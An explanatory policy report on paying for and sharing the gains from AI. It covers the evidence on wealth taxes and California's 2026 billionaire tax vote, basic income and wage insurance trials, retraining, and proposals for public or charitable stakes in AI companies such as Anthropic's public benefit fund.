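A wealth tax applies to a person's whole wealth, whether or not it earned any income that year. A 2 percent tax takes 40 percent of the return on an investment that earns 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent of the return on one that earns 20 percent. It therefore takes a smaller share of exceptional profits than of ordinary ones, while a tax on economic rent does the opposite. But a wealth tax reaches fortunes held in shares the owner never sells, which an income tax usually misses.

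Swiss cantons set their own wealth tax rates and change them at different times, which creates a natural experiment. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Switzerland* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, its residents' reported wealth was at least 43 percent higher after six years. People moving between cantons accounted for about a quarter of the effect and rising house prices for about a fifth. Extra saving explained little of the rest, and Swiss banks don't report their domestic customers' wealth to the tax authorities, which suggests that much of the remaining effect came from reduced evasion.

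Seim (2017) found a far smaller response in Sweden, where banks did report wealth to the government. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Sweden* implies that a one-point cut in the wealth tax rate would raise reported wealth by well under 1 percent. The method mainly captured how people near the tax threshold adjusted their returns, so it could miss slower changes in saving. Still, the contrast suggests that avoidance depends heavily on whether the government gets its information from banks or from taxpayers.

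Few people left Scandinavia because of wealth taxes. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) studied reforms in Denmark and Sweden and estimated that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. Such averages are a poor guide to AI fortunes, because a handful of people can own much of what a government wants to tax.

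### California's billionaire tax

California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have taxed billionaires once, at 5 percent of their net worth, generally excluding real estate and pensions. According to the state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care. Taxpayers could have spread their payments over five years for an extra charge.

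Estimates of the revenue differed widely:

| Estimate by | Wealth tax revenue | Effect on income tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues | about $100 billion | comparatively minor |
| Legislative Analyst’s Office | tens of billions | probably a loss of less than $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | about $40 billion | a loss large enough to leave the state $25 billion worse off |

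Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, support the higher figure. Saez also gave the campaign unpaid advice. The lowest estimate comes from *Prop 40* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. It is lower mainly because at least six billionaires, including Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, announced that they had left before 1 January. Together the six owned about $536 billion, close to 30 percent of the wealth the tax would have covered. Supporters replied that nobody could legally change residence in the 77 days between the measure's filing and the deadline, so the six would still have owed the tax.

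According to libertylensecon, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* puts revenue at $67.5 billion after removing those six and a few other people and assets. The paper then uses research on European wealth taxes to argue that the true number of departures was probably almost twice as high. Boll and colleagues also used research on wealth taxes and migration, but concluded that even an annual tax on California's billionaires would raise substantial revenue after accounting for departures.

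The claim of a net loss depends on income taxes that the state would lose forever. To turn a gain of $40 billion into a loss of $25 billion, those future taxes would have to be worth $65 billion today. Even if the state lost $1 billion in the first year, roughly the official upper limit, the lost taxes would be worth that much only if the interest rate used to value them exceeded their growth rate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Such a small gap is possible, but it makes the result depend heavily on taxes many decades from now. The critics also expect California to lose start-ups and jobs, which these figures exclude.

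California voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The $378 million billionaires spent against the tax was less than 1 percent of even the lowest estimate of its revenue, so it was a sensible investment for them if it had any real chance of changing the result. Their spending may not have decided the vote, since Governor Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax.

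Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can remove the ban. Voters still supported some taxes on the rich. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Californians extended an income tax increase on people earning more than $371,000 in the same election, and that voters in Washington state upheld a tax on incomes above $1 million.

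### Senator Warren's proposal

A national tax is harder to escape than a state tax, because people can't avoid it by moving to another state. In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a national wealth tax, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a new tax on the energy that data centres use. The revenue would pay for health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. Warren gave no rates, so nobody can yet estimate how much the plan would raise.

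Warren argues that the present tax code rewards companies for replacing people with machines. A US employer that pays a $100,000 salary owes $7,650 in payroll tax, but owes none on a machine of the same price. Companies can often deduct the whole cost of equipment immediately. Korinek and Lockwood note that when a company borrows to buy equipment, deducting both the interest and the cost of the equipment early can turn the tax on the investment into a subsidy. Ending that subsidy would be easier to justify than a special tax on AI, because it would only stop the government from favouring machines over workers.

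The energy tax is simple to calculate, since data centres already have electricity meters. It would fall on their operators and, through higher prices, on people and companies that use AI. Operators could reduce it by buying more efficient chips, which would ease the strain on the electricity grid but also reduce the revenue. They could also avoid the tax by building in other countries. An energy tax would suit the aim of making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, but it would be a poor way to tax AI profits, because a highly profitable company and one making losses would owe the same for each unit of electricity.

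## Trials of cash payments, wage insurance and retraining

A government that taxed AI profits could send everyone cash, top up the pay of people who had to take a worse job, or train them for a better one. Researchers have tested all three, but only in economies that depended on human labour, and mostly on people who were poor or had lost jobs to foreign competition. In the most careful large US trial of cash, recipients worked slightly less. Wage insurance got older workers back into jobs sooner, and retraining helped most when it prepared people for jobs that local employers were trying to fill.

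### A thousand dollars a month for three years

The research group OpenResearch ran the trial with the closest ties to the AI industry. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman has often argued that AI may make a basic income necessary. Public research grants helped pay for the analysis.

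*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment lowered participation in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so a $1,000 payment raised its total income by about $720.

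Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the data rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. They also did not start noticeably more businesses or earn more degrees. Other members of their households did take up more education and training, according to *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026).

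Most of the money went on ordinary living costs. Recipients spent $67 a month more on food, $52 more on rent and $50 more on transport than the control group, as Truthout reports, and about 26 percent more on supporting other people. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. The trial found few significant effects on health. Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level, perhaps because they got used to the money or knew it would stop.

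### Finland, Kenya and Alaska

Studies elsewhere have found less effect on work, or none.

| Place | Who received money | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Participation down 4.1 points, 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed adults | €560 a month in place of benefits | 2 years | No significant change in the first year |
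| Kenya | Adults in 195 villages | About $22 a month, or about $500 once | 12 years, 2 years or a single payment | No fall in total work |
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | $1,606 in 2019, varies yearly | Permanent, since 1982 | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 points |

The payments changed different things, so the results conflict less than the last column suggests. In Finland the money replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, but people could keep it if they found a job. The trial therefore increased the financial gain from working without making the unemployed richer. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that this stronger incentive didn't significantly change how many days people worked in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but by then the government had changed the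 benefit rules, which affected the two groups differently. Recipients also rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group, although fewer than a third of either group answered the survey.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly made payments to people, many of whom had been too poor to buy stock or equipment. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that recipients moved from working for others to running small businesses and worked about as much in total. During the pandemic, recipients reported somewhat less hunger and depression than people in villages without payments.

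Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They suggest that some people worked less, but that residents' extra spending created enough jobs to make up for it. The dividend is also small. In 2019 it was worth about 3 percent of a $50,000 salary, whereas OpenResearch's payment raised household income by about 40 percent. In a rich country, a large payment that adds to people's income rather than replacing a benefit probably reduces work by a moderate amount.

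### Why reviews of US pilots disagree

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of these assigned people at random and published results on employment. Cash raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four that paid at least 500 people.

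The large trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If a pilot compares 151 recipients with 175 other people, and about half of each group has a job, chance can easily move the result by 11 percentage points in either direction. Many pilots also lost track of participants, with an average of 37 percent dropping out of the data and 55 percent in Los Angeles. Even among the large trials, the effect varied. Vivalt and colleagues note that $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, had no significant effect on employment, while an average of $450 a month for two years in Compton, California, moderately reduced earned income.

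By contrast, Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes. The organisation has funded pilots and campaigns for cash payments. Counting programmes gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000, and the review includes some studies without random assignment. Many recipients followed from 2021 onwards would have returned to work as the pandemic eased, even without the cash. Still, neither review found anything like a mass withdrawal from work.

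### Payments to people who lost work to AI

In March 2026 two US non-profit groups, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched the AI Dividend, a pilot that pays $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. They planned to pay 25 to 50 people and started with $300,000, enough for 25. They hoped to hand out $3 million during the year by pressing AI companies to contribute. By late May the pilot had nearly 50 participants. It also offers training because building AI skills takes time, money and connections, one of the organisers told a journalist quoted by Moneywise.

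No results had appeared by early December. The pilot is too small to measure an effect on employment, because comparing 50 recipients with 50 similar people would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. It may still show how laid-off office workers use the money, which is worth knowing because earlier pilots mostly recruited people on low incomes.

News reports called the payments a basic income. BIEN (2026), an international network of basic income researchers and supporters, replied that the payments do not meet its definition, which requires the money to go to everyone.

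Since late 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has paid each resident citizen about $200 every three months, whatever their income and whether or not they work. 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026) calls it the first country with a nationwide basic income. The payments are regular, unconditional and close to universal, so they count as a national basic income under the usual definition, which sets no minimum amount. People who think "basic" should mean enough to live on can reasonably disagree, since the payments come to about $67 a month. The claim that the country was first is also doubtful, because Iran began paying nearly all its households every month in 2010.

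### Wage insurance

Under a US scheme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, the government paid those who took a lower-paid job up to half of the difference in pay for up to two years. For example, a 55-year-old who lost a job that paid $44,000 and could only find one that paid $36,000 could get up to $4,000 a year.

Workers qualified for wage insurance from the age of 50, so *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records covering 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after that age. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the paper subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms where the government had refused workers trade assistance.

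Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. This advantage faded to nothing after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who had earned about $68,600. The gain came mainly from returning to work sooner. The scheme didn't move people into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped it would. It paid for itself, because the government's savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together exceeded what it spent on the top-ups.

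Wage insurance schemes in Canada and Germany did less well than the US one. A Canadian trial offered a more generous 75 percent of the difference between old and new wages, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the US scheme, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than that. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few took part. The US results are promising, but they come from a single programme for older workers. In a national scheme that covered many more people, participants would also compete with each other for the same vacancies.

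The US programme lapsed in 2022. Third Way, a centrist think tank, now proposes federal wage insurance for workers who may not recover their lost income through retraining alone. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out that it would be hard to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, and suggests looking for evidence such as mass layoffs or shrinking employment in an occupation. Even then, wage insurance would not help the group in which the labour-market studies found the clearest decline, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no earlier wage to insure.

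### Why some retraining works

Dynan and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Katz and others that found mixed results from US government training programmes, with few large and lasting gains in earnings. Solon and Gramm go further, arguing that past programmes did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who launched a $500 million fund for workers' transitions in 2026, is more hopeful in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Anthropic is one of the fund's partners, although 凤凰网 reports that the company acknowledged in an August paper that large government training programmes had not brought lasting improvements in employment or pay.

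The same review by Katz and others found substantial and persistent gains from sectoral programmes. These programmes pick an industry that is hiring locally, screen applicants, teach both technical and social skills, and help with problems outside the classroom. For instance, a hospital that needs technicians might tell a college what to teach and then interview the people who finish, whereas a general computing course has no such link to an employer.

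Because the programmes screen applicants, the results apply only to people who were accepted, and those turned away might gain much less. A graduate may also take a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

Training can help even people from declining industries. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied trade assistance, which combined training with longer unemployment benefits. Applications were assigned almost at random to officials, some of whom approved more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over the following decade, but their yearly advantage had faded by the end. Hyman suspects it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI speeds up that change, short, repeatable courses seem better than one long degree. Dynan and colleagues also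 cite a study of Italian jobseekers which found that retraining works better when the new occupation fits how people see themselves.

### What $1,000 a month for every adult would cost

Paying each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion before any savings elsewhere. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so the payments would equal about 62 percent of its revenue. They would also equal about a tenth of US output. If AI doubled output and the payment stayed the same, their share of output would fall to a twentieth.

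The net cost of cash payments depends on who pays the taxes that fund them. If a dentist receives $12,000 and owes $12,000 more in tax, government spending and revenue rise equally and the dentist is no better or worse off. Higher taxes of the kinds discussed earlier could recover much of the money this way.

Cutting existing benefits would also save money, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that a basic income sends a much larger share of its money to childless, healthy and middle-income adults than current programmes do. A disabled widow who lost $15,000 in benefits and gained a $12,000 basic income would be $3,000 poorer.

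Paying only people put out of work by AI would cost far less. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI keeps about 3 million more people out of work at any given time. Giving each of them $1,000 a month would cost $36 billion a year, about 1 percent as much as the broader scheme. But officials would have to decide who qualified, and recipients would have less reason to look for a job because they would lose the money when they found one.

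### What the trials leave open

A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to push up rents. If every tenant in Chicago had another $1,000 a month and builders could not add flats quickly, landlords could charge more and keep part of the money. The best evidence on prices again comes from Kenya, where Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) gave about $1,000 each to 10,500 households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* reports that local prices rose by only about 0.1 percent, and that nearby shops and workers who had received nothing also gained. This result may not hold for rents in a crowded city, where adding homes is harder than serving more customers was for Kenyan shops. The effect on wages is also uncertain, since employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs if everyone could afford to refuse them.

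People may also respond differently to permanent payments. The effect on earnings grew over OpenResearch's three years, which suggests that a lasting payment might reduce work more. But people who know the payments will end have a reason to take time off while they last, so a temporary trial could also overstate the reduction. In Kenya, people promised 12 years of payments built up their businesses more than people promised two.

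Nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes to finance the trial. If every US adult received $1,000 a month and other household income fell by 28 cents per dollar, as it did in the trial, the total fall would be about $900 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that rich and middle-aged people would react like young people on low incomes, and it leaves out the effects of the taxes needed to fund the payments.

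The loss would matter much less if there were few jobs. When a nurse drops a shift today, the hospital may struggle to cover it. If machines did most of the work, someone who gave up a job would free it for another person who wanted one.

### Standing and bargaining power

People may want more from work than money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67 percent thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent a universal payment. In an experiment among refugees from Myanmar, paid work improved wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's Amodei has called a basic income "better than nothing"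 but would prefer a society where everyone can contribute.

Part of the unhappiness that unemployment causes may come from custom. Germans who have been unemployed for a long time become much more satisfied with life when they officially retire, although they had no job before or after. They seem to have suffered because people their age were expected to work. If hardly anyone had a job, the shame of not working might fade, though nobody knows how quickly.

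Bargaining power is harder to replace than income. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that governments may introduce a basic income only after the labour market collapses, when the people who need it would have little power to keep the payments adequate. They accept that an earlier basic income could help people invest in skills and technology while they still have some leverage. Supporters of basic income reply that cash gives people leverage. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public appeal with more than 1,000 signatures, says that unconditional income brings "exit power", the ability to walk away from a bad job.

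OpenResearch's results offer only weak support for that reply. Recipients applied for fewer jobs, so they may have been choosier, but they did not get better pay or conditions. A permanent payment to everyone might help workers more, because an employer could not turn to other applicants who needed the money more urgently. But refusing a job, like striking, gives workers leverage only while employers need them, so $1,000 a month would not help a waiter bargain with a restaurant that runs on robots.

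## Shared ownership of AI: existing funds, company pledges and bills

Universal basic capital would give the public shares in AI companies, which gain value as the companies grow. Some people prefer this to cash payments because a government can end those with a single vote. By December 2026 the idea existed mostly as bills and pledges. The two leading model developers had set aside large blocks of shares for public purposes, but ordinary people neither owned nor voted those shares.

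### Shares now or taxes later

Huang and Manning, one of whom works at Anthropic, use the term "predistribution" for giving citizens a share of the AI industry before it grows. If a country gives its citizens a tenth of an AI industry worth $1 trillion and the industry grows to $20 trillion, their share will be worth $2 trillion without another law. A government that waited would have to tax the owners of a $20 trillion industry, who Huang and Manning think might be powerful enough to escape meaningful taxation. They trace predistribution to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a society in which most people own productive property was more just than a welfare state that leaves wealth concentrated.

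Owning shares in a company is similar to taxing it. A government that owns 20 percent of a company without voting rights gets 20 percent of whatever the company pays out, much as it would from a 20 percent tax on payouts. Giving up shares early is also costly for the present owners, because today's price already includes the profits investors expect. But a government's claim as a shareholder is harder to avoid than a tax. A company can reduce its tax by moving profits to a subsidiary in a tax haven, but its shareholders, including the government, still own the subsidiary through the company.

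Huang and Manning's main historical example is the GI Bill, the 1944 US law that gave veterans access to education and to home and business loans. They credit it with helping to create a large middle class. But much of what it provided was education, which raises income through wages, so the law is weak evidence about an economy that no longer needs workers.

In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply during very high inflation. Within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry, partly because later auctions favoured insiders. Giving everyone shares keeps ownership widespread only if people can't sell them or don't need the money.

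### The case against public stakes

The first objection is that people who bought AI shares, including pension savers, did so under existing law, and a compulsory transfer would take part of what they paid for. Supporters reply that the public contributed first, because companies trained AI on other people's writing and built on publicly funded research. Senator Sanders takes this view in the quotation that Hale (2026) uses as a headline, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*. The argument supports giving the public a share, but it doesn't show whether that share should be 5 percent or 50 percent.

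The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property. If courts treated a transfer of shares as a taking rather than a tax, the government would have to pay for the shares, and the public would gain little.

Investors might also hold back. If they expect to lose half of any AI company that succeeds, a start-up has to promise them $200 for every $100 they would otherwise require. A single transfer from existing companies would avoid this if investors believed it would never happen again, but a government that had done it once would struggle to convince them.

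Government ownership could also give officials political control over AI companies. Officials with half the votes in a company could choose its managers or change what its models tell users. In the dispute over military use of Claude, a government with a controlling stake could have replaced Anthropic's directors instead of punishing the company.

Owning companies also gives a government a reason to regulate them lightly. If a public fund held $7 trillion of AI shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $1,030. A safety rule that lowered share prices by a tenth would cut that annual payment by about $103. Governments already profit from companies through corporate taxes, but few voters notice the effect on their own bank accounts. Huang and Manning suggest that a trucking company might give the government shares in return for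 permission to run driverless lorries. A government agency would then be judging the safety of lorries whose approval would earn the government shares.

Shares without votes would make political control less likely. They would also remove the control that distinguishes owning a company from receiving a cheque.

### Five questions about each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the money | What triggers payment | Who can cancel it |
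|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | The state | Managers at the central bank | The national budget | Yearly budget | Parliament |
| Windfall clause (proposed) | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders | Public causes | Profits above a set share of world output | The parties to the contract |
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Investors and staff, with capped returns | A nonprofit's board ran the company | The nonprofit | Returns above the cap | OpenAI, subject to state attorneys general |
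| OpenAI since 2025 | A foundation, initially about 26% | The foundation, which also appoints the board | Causes the foundation chooses | The foundation's decision | The foundation, subject to state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Nobody | Recipients Anthropic's board chooses, later four managers | Their decision | Anthropic, until it adopts binding rules |
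| Sanders's bill | A national fund, 50% | The fund, if the shares carry votes | All Americans | Yearly, 5% of the fund's value | Congress |
| South Korean idea | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders | All South Koreans | Unusually high tax revenue | The government |

### Norway's oil fund

Norway's fund is the usual model for shared ownership, although much of its money comes from taxes. Huang and Manning note that the state taxes oil profits at 78 percent. The state also earns money from its own stakes in oil fields, and it uses the proceeds from both to buy shares. Norway could set such a high rate partly because companies can't move an oil field to another country. It also claimed the seabed in 1963, six years before the first big discovery, so there were no rich oil owners to resist.

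Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate most of the companies the fund owns shares in, whereas a US fund would own shares in companies that Congress regulates. Norway's fund may also hold at most 10 percent of a company's voting shares, which limits its influence. In November 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes.

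The fund's shareholdings have still affected Norwegian policy. The same month, parliament paused the fund's rules for excluding companies on ethical grounds, partly because the government feared that the rules would force the fund to sell its shares in large US technology companies.

Unlike Alaskans, Norwegians get no personal dividend from their sovereign wealth fund. The government follows a guideline of spending about 3 percent of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget. Voters control that money only through elections, so the fund depends on Norwegian democracy at least as much as it protects that democracy.

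### Promises to share extreme profits

The windfall clause commits a company to give away part of any extraordinary profits, without changing who owns the company. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed an example schedule in which a company gives away none of its profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of those between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

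If world output is $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia would make a profit of about $261 billion a year and owe $1.4 billion. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if it earned the roughly $100 billion a year that would justify its share price.

Directors owe duties to stockholders, who might sue if a company promised away their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, allows reasonable donations, and that courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Signing may also benefit the company by attracting staff and making harsher regulation less likely. If directors see a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $251 billion, the promise costs $251 million on average. The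 argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely, so a company would have to sign early.

Huang and Manning doubt that a company would keep such a promise once it was powerful enough to owe much under it. OpenAI's experience partly supports them. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps were to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, before the cap had produced any money for the nonprofit, OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares. Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many competitors.

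The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company in exchange. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap, which would limit them to $1 trillion, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion under the new arrangement. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion under the new arrangement. The change gives the nonprofit more money in an ordinary success and much less in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. The foundation can get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of the difference.

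The nonprofit received something in return for giving up the cap partly because the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change. Company pledges seem to last longer when someone outside the company has the legal power to enforce them.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes the pledge as one of AI companies' responses to growing public hostility. The company still needed the approval three days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

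By 19 November Anthropic had transferred 846,840,960 shares, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. The transfer required stockholders' consent, so they had presumably approved it by then, but the report doesn't mention a vote. At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion, enough for a single payment of about $207 to each American.

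The board may give the fund up to another 2 percent of the company each time the share price rises by half. The first milestone is $124.50 and the second about $187. To reach a milestone, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the fund could receive up to another 10 percent of the company, but the board decides each time and could give nothing more.

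The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, a legal form that gives Anthropic a great deal of freedom. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) justifies this form by the flexibility to choose between kinds of giving, such as large donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's board decides who gets money until it approves separate rules for the fund. After that, the decisions will first be made by three of Anthropic's co-founders and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. No one the fund might help has a right to payment.

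The fund can't expect much income from holding the shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". To pay anyone, the fund would have to sell shares or give them away. Its shares carry no votes, but they generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so selling shares to fund payments would gradually give votes to the buyers.

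Anthropic says it has set aside a total of about 20 percent of its shares for public benefit. Most of the rest depends on the co-founders' promised donations and the scheme that matches employees' gifts. The prospectus describes the co-founders' promises as voluntary and revocable.

### What a public stake would pay

Sanders's bill would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a national fund, which would pay Americans 5 percent of its value each year, 凤凰网 reports. A fund with $2 trillion of shares would pay out $100 billion a year, or $294 for each of 340 million Americans, which is less than $25 a month. At the bill's target of $7 trillion, each person would receive about $86 a month.

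Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. At the same 5 percent payout, that would require a fund of about $65 trillion, more than a third of all US household wealth. If AI shares returned 15 percent a year and the fund paid out 5 percent, a $7 trillion fund would reach $65 trillion in about 23 years. With a 7 percent return, it would take more than a century. A public stake could therefore replace wages only if AI became far more valuable, which is also when people would be most likely to need the income.

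In 2021, Altman proposed a slower transfer, which Diamant (2026) describes in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*. Companies above a certain value would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and the fund would distribute cash and stock to adults. At that rate, existing owners would own half of each company after about 27 years. Investors would have time to adjust, but also to lobby for repeal.

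President Trump said in June 2026 that the public would become very rich if the government held stakes in technology companies. His administration had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants the government had previously promised. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Citizens receive no dividend from the stake.

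In May Kim Yong-beom, a former South Korean presidential policy chief, suggested using the extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay everyone an "AI dividend". 凤凰网 objects that leading AI companies earn little or nothing that a government could tax. That is less of a problem in South Korea because the large profits so far have gone to chip companies, and the country is home to the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. But the dividend would shrink when the boom ended, and it would give citizens no shares in the companies or other claim on them.

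### Compute instead of money

Altman has since become less sure about handing out cash and now favours giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs a future model. People could use their share, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. Huang and Manning mention that governments could similarly treat computing power as a public utility and guarantee each citizen and organisation a basic allocation, but they warn that countries already compete for computing power.

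People with little use for their share of compute would probably sell it to a bank. If most people did this, the scheme would amount to a cash payment whose size depended on the price of compute. That price could fall quickly, so a fixed number of operations might soon be worth very little. A fixed percentage of all compute would grow with the total supply. In Growiec and colleagues' model it would be the better asset, because income eventually goes to the owners of scarce hardware rather than software.

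Altman has not said whether people would receive a right to use the machines or some other claim on what AI produces. If they received a right of use, the company would still own the data centre, choose which models to offer and set the rules for using them. People could gain some power by pooling their slices, for example to help a union check an employer's accounts, but only if the company couldn't withdraw them.

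### Polls on public stakes

Nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, according to a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight. When the pollsters told people that Sanders backed the proposal, support was 64 percent. Diamant's account of the survey omits the sample size and the exact wording. Wording matters a great deal when an idea is unfamiliar, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned that their own pension funds would lose shares.

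In the same survey, 89 percent supported making companies publish their internal safety tests and 81 percent supported letting the government block risky systems. Such high support for every measure could mean that Americans broadly distrust AI companies, or that the wording of the questions encouraged agreement. Support may also fall during a campaign. California's voters rejected the billionaire tax after its opponents spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and a bill that took half of every large AI company would give its opponents far more reason to spend.

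### Who would gain control

Anthropic's share structure separates income from control. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but neither has a vote on general matters. The founders' 50.1 percent of those votes gives them no claim on profits, but it lets them decide who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

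A public fund that acquired half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would therefore have only about a quarter of the general votes and could not elect any director on its own. A law meant to give the public control would have to change the voting rules as well as the ownership.

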